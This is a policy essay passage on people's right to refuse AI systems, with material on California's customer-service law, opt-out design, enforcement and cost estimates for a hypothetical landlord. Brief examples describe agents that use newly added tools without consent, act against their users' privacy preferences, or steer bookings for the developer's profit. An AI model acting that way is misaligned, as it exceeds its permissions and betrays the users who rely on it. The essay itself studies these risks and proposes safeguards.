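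Being able to refuse each feature separately would have helped the Gmail users who had to give up spellchecking to get rid of Gemini. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) propose this for messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. AI assistants would stay off until a user turned them on, and the app would ask about each feature separately. Agreeing to use an assistant would not let the company train on that use. Someone who ignored all the questions would keep the encryption they had signed up for, which matters because most people never open the settings.

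California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, comes closest to guaranteeing a usable alternative. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on the law's main rule. From 1 January 2027, a company with at least $500 million in annual revenue must connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day.

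The June version of the bill, summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), also dealt with companies that remove the alternative themselves, a problem the European courts have yet to address. It exempted companies from providing telephone support if they had none on 1 January 2026, so a company that closed its phone lines that March couldn't have used the exemption. But the bill had the same weakness as Spain's law, because the person who answered didn't need the power to overrule the AI.

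A ban on penalties covers retaliation outside the function that the person refused. A landlord might have a human answer a tenant's calls, as she asked, and then decline to renew her lease. California's ban on retaliation for using privacy rights is a good model. Under the text in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a business may not even suggest that a consumer who uses those rights will get a worse price or service. The exception for price differences that reflect the value of a person's data would have to be removed, since somebody who wants a human to answer the phone isn't withholding any data. Hiding the way to refuse should count as a penalty too. EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026) reports a study that found Google, Meta and OpenAI don't clearly link to their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies.

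Refusing AI at sign-up does not stop the company from adding it later. Kochar and colleagues demonstrated this with a productivity assistant whose user had agreed to file access and web search. Six months later, an update added a tool for sending email and another that tracked the user's behaviour. The assistant could use both tools immediately unless a consent check kept them off until the user approved them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that most of the five commercial agents it examined let users change permissions they had already given, but few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems it surveyed did.

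Refusing later can't undo training that has already happened, and Knodel and colleagues want companies to tell users so. This limit is the best argument for asking users' permission before training starts, even if they may refuse other uses at any time.

The provider should have to prove compliance because users can't see inside its systems. The users who sued Google over Gemini failed partly because they could allege only what Gemini might have read. South Korea already puts the burden of proof on companies that collect data. California puts it on businesses that charge more to people who use their privacy rights, under the regulation reproduced in Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices*. Companies would also need to keep records that somebody can check. RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* describes AudAgent, which compares an agent's actions with a company's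 privacy policy or the user's own preferences and flags risky ones. Its developers complain that policies use terms too vague to check against, such as "personal information".

Finally, most people won't sue over a chatbot, and the history of browser signals suggests that a refusal nobody enforces doesn't last. Kochar and colleagues recount how P3P, a format in which websites could describe their data practices to browsers, failed for lack of enforcement. So did Do Not Track, a signal that websites could ignore. Global Privacy Control is backed by law, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases against companies over it. Compliance is slowly improving.

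Public prosecutors enforce California's customer service law and can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under it. The June version only required companies to make a "good faith effort", which they could show by using commercially reasonable standards. A Slashdot commenter predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then say the customer didn't pick up. European law also lets organisations such as noyb and BEUC bring complaints, and they have more time to collect evidence than a single customer does.

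### What refusal would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that the invented letting company's 4,000 flats produce 100,000 requests a year, or about two per flat each month. Suppose also that the AI agent handles a request for $0.50 and an employee handles one for $12, the cost of about 15 minutes' work by someone who costs $80,000 a year. Each refusal would then add $11.50 to the company's costs.

It is hard to predict how many tenants would refuse. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a 2024 Ipsos paper in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human. Fewer people insist when they have to wait. The Senate committee cites another 2024 survey, in which 81% of 594 consumers would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or 13% of all respondents, would wait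 11 minutes or more. People may not do what they tell a survey they would, and chatbots have improved a lot since 2024. Still, the figures suggest that a company can greatly reduce refusals by answering slowly.

| Share of requests refused | Extra cost a year | Per request, spread over all requests | Per flat per month | Share of revenue if the company owns the flats | Share of revenue if it manages them for an 8% fee |
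|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $57,500 | $0.58 | $1.20 | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 13% | $149,500 | $1.50 | $3.11 | 0.16% | 1.9% |
| 60% | $690,000 | $6.90 | $14.38 | 0.7% | 9% |

The revenue figures assume a rent of $2,000 a month, as in the Californian example.

If only 5% of requests went to a person, a claim of hardship would be hard to take seriously. Employees would have cost $1.2 million for all 100,000 requests and the agent costs $50,000, so the company saved $1.15 million by switching. It keeps 95% of that saving if 5% of requests go to a person, and 40% if 60% do. On these figures, even if every request went to a person, the company would be no worse off than before it introduced the AI.

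The hardship argument is stronger if the company has passed its savings on in lower rents, because it would have to raise them again. It is also stronger if the company manages the flats for other owners, since 9% of revenue could then be its whole profit, or if it is too small to keep an employee busy. The 5,000 refusals in the first row take 1,250 hours, but keeping a phone line open ten hours a day, five days a week, takes 2,600 hours a year. If the staff had no other work, the line would cost about $126,000, roughly twice what the simple calculation gives. Appointments solve most of this problem, because one employee can then make the calls in a block.

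The fourth situation is a service that earns very little from each user. Meta's revenue per European Facebook user was a little over $6 a month in 2023, so one $12 call would use up about two months of that revenue. CalChamber (2026) complained that an early version of the Californian bill wasn't limited to paid services. Later versions excluded free services, which is understandable for phone support but leaves WhatsApp's users with nothing.

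### Who should pay?

If refusers paid the full $11.50 per request, a tenant with two requests a month would pay $23, and tenants in the worst-maintained flats would pay the most. If the company spread the cost over all its tenants, each flat would pay $1.20 a month at a 5% refusal rate. Tenants who are happy with the agent could object that they are subsidising other people's preferences. But the company already spreads the cost of tenants who call every week over those who never call, and many people who refuse an AI do so because it failed to help them.

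The better reason to charge the company first is that only the company can reduce refusals. A landlord facing a $690,000 bill has a strong incentive to find out why 60% of its tenants avoid the agent. If tenants paid, the landlord could leave the agent as bad as it is. If the landlord paid, competition for tenants would determine how much of the cost ended up in rents.

A company that proved hardship from audited accounts could get relief in stages. It could first offer appointments instead of immediate calls, then longer waits for requests that aren't urgent. Only then could it charge a small capped fee, and people who can't use the AI wouldn't pay it. The cost of rehiring staff it had dismissed shouldn't count toward hardship, a question California's 2023 hardship test left open.

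A company could also reduce refusals by having the agent hand the cases it is unsure about to a person. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes this as an underdeveloped line of research, with a trade-off between the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the limited time of the people who take the rest. This would help tenants whose problems the agent is unsure about, but tenants whom it confidently misunderstands would still need a right to refuse.

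### Hard cases

Some services consist entirely of AI. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot has asked for a machine's answers, so it would be unreasonable to make the company hire people to type replies. The user could still refuse advertising, memory and the use of their data for training, since the chatbot can answer without them. The difficulty is stopping other companies from calling themselves AI services too. A workable test is whether the customer gets anything besides the AI's output, such as a home, a loan, a job or medical treatment. If so, the AI is only a way of delivering it, and people should be able to refuse the AI. A translation app would count as a pure AI service, since its users can hire a human translator instead.

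In other cases the AI may be safer than the human alternative. Patients may already refuse the treatment their doctor thinks best, and the same principle should let them refuse a more accurate diagnosis by software, as long as somebody tells them about the difference in accuracy. That principle doesn't cover refusals that endanger other people. If an AI agent monitors a building's boilers for carbon monoxide, one tenant's refusal could kill the neighbours, so the landlord should be able to insist on the monitoring. The landlord would have to prove the safety benefit with evidence from actual buildings and use the readings for nothing else.

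Fraud detection is harder, because fraudsters would be the first to refuse it. A company should therefore be able to run the check on everyone. People could still refuse to let the software act alone, so an employee would have to look at the evidence before the company froze an account or rejected an application. An applicant whose payslip looked forged could bring the original or let the company ring the employer. An April version of the Californian bill had a much wider exception, for any situation in which pressure to answer quickly might increase fraud. Almost any bank could have claimed that exception, which doesn't appear in the committee's list from June.

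Small providers would struggle to keep staff for a handful of refusals. California exempts companies with $500 million or less in revenue, but that is far too generous. The invented letting company takes in $96 million a year if it owns its flats, so its tenants would get nothing from the law. It would be better to put part of the duty on the software vendor. A landlord with 2,000 requests a year and a 5% refusal rate would get about two calls a week, too few to justify an employee, but a vendor with hundreds of such landlords could run one call centre for all of them. Its staff would need authority from each landlord to approve repairs.

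### Harms that one person's refusal can't reach

Individual refusal does little to protect people when the harm depends on what others do. If one member of a group chat turns on an assistant that reads the conversation, it reads everyone else's messages too. Knodel and colleagues therefore ask for group consent, though a single member could then block a feature that everyone else wants. They also point out that encryption protects journalists and dissidents partly because ordinary people use it too, so using it attracts no attention. If most people let an AI read their chats, the few who refused would stand out.

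People also can't refuse an AI agent if they don't recognise it as one. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 21 of 30 AI agents had no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. The Californian law at least requires customer service chatbots to disclose this clearly.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how a right to refuse affects a whole population. Strangers meet in pairs, and each chooses an AI to act for them that either cooperates or exploits cooperators. Each person sees the other's choice and can decline to deal with them, in which case both get a fixed payoff. If this payoff is better than being exploited but worse than cooperating successfully, one stable outcome is that everybody picks a cooperative AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. But there are other stable outcomes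 where people's cooperative values still erode. And if walking away is worse than being exploited, nobody ever gains by refusing. A tenant with nowhere else to live is in roughly that position, so a veto has to let people refuse the AI and still keep the service.

A veto also doesn't help when the AI has shaped what someone wants so that they don't want to refuse. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* gives the example of a student who chooses computer science when AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also reducing the number of junior programming jobs. The student has plenty of options and nobody forces the decision, but the paper treats this as an illusion of opting because "opting", in its sense, requires a person to understand what they are taking on and giving up.

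The paper's remedy, counterfactual reparation, would have institutions keep records of the assumptions behind an AI's advice, give second chances to people it misled, and keep alternatives visible before anyone makes an irreversible commitment. The paper is vague about who would pay or how to trace a bad career to a chatbot's advice. The demand to keep alternatives open is more practical and bears directly on refusal. A company should have to keep a human channel open from the start, because if it only has to create one once somebody asks, the first tenants to refuse will wait for months.

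### Would something else work better?

Competition would make a veto less important if people could easily take their data and leave. The GDPR gives people a right to move some of their data, and the Digital Markets Act adds stronger rules for the largest platforms. Both help someone who wants to switch chatbots, but they don't help a tenant who would have to move house to avoid a landlord's AI system.

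Competition authorities can do more by forbidding a practice directly. Knodel and colleagues describe how India's authority fined Meta about $25.4 million after WhatsApp's 2021 policy made users share data with Meta's other companies, with no way to opt out. The authority also banned such sharing for advertising for five years, which would have protected users who had never looked for a setting. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine in November 2025 but lifted the ban.

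Outright bans suit uses that endanger bystanders or that hardly anyone would freely accept. The EU has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons. Knodel and colleagues would rule out training shared models on encrypted messages, because a model's answers to one person could reveal what another had written. A ban protects people even if they never read a notice, but it also applies to those who would have liked the feature. A ban on AI letting agents would take away a service that some tenants prefer, such as being able to report a leak at three in the morning.

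Regulators can also use a temporary ban to get users a better way to refuse. Knodel and colleagues report that when Meta began training AI on Brazilians' data, users had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Brazil's regulator suspended the policy, then lifted the suspension after Meta made changes.

A duty of loyalty would require a company to act in the interests of the people whose data it holds, much as a lawyer must for a client. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed one in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would suit personal AI agents well, because users can't foresee each step and have to trust the agent's judgement. An agent that booked a worse hotel because the hotel paid its developer would break the duty, even if its terms of service allowed it. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar idea in 2019, arguing that a company funded by advertising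 can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. The conflict is even plainer when a tenant deals with a landlord's AI agent, because the agent works for the landlord. A law could require it to be honest with tenants, but could hardly require it to put their interests before the landlord's.

Collective bargaining may be the most promising alternative, because a group can refuse when an individual can't risk it. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI but lets them use it if the studio agrees. Since 2022, San Francisco has required landlords to confer in good faith with tenants' associations. The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members want to keep their jobs as well as help frustrated callers, sponsored California's customer service law.

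A tenants' association could demand that the letting company staff a phone line, and show that it would cost about $1.20 per flat a month. If the company refused, the association could organise a rent strike, which no single tenant could do. But most tenants might vote to give up the phone line in return for lower rent, even though a few can't use the agent. Those few would still need a right to refuse that their neighbours couldn't bargain away.
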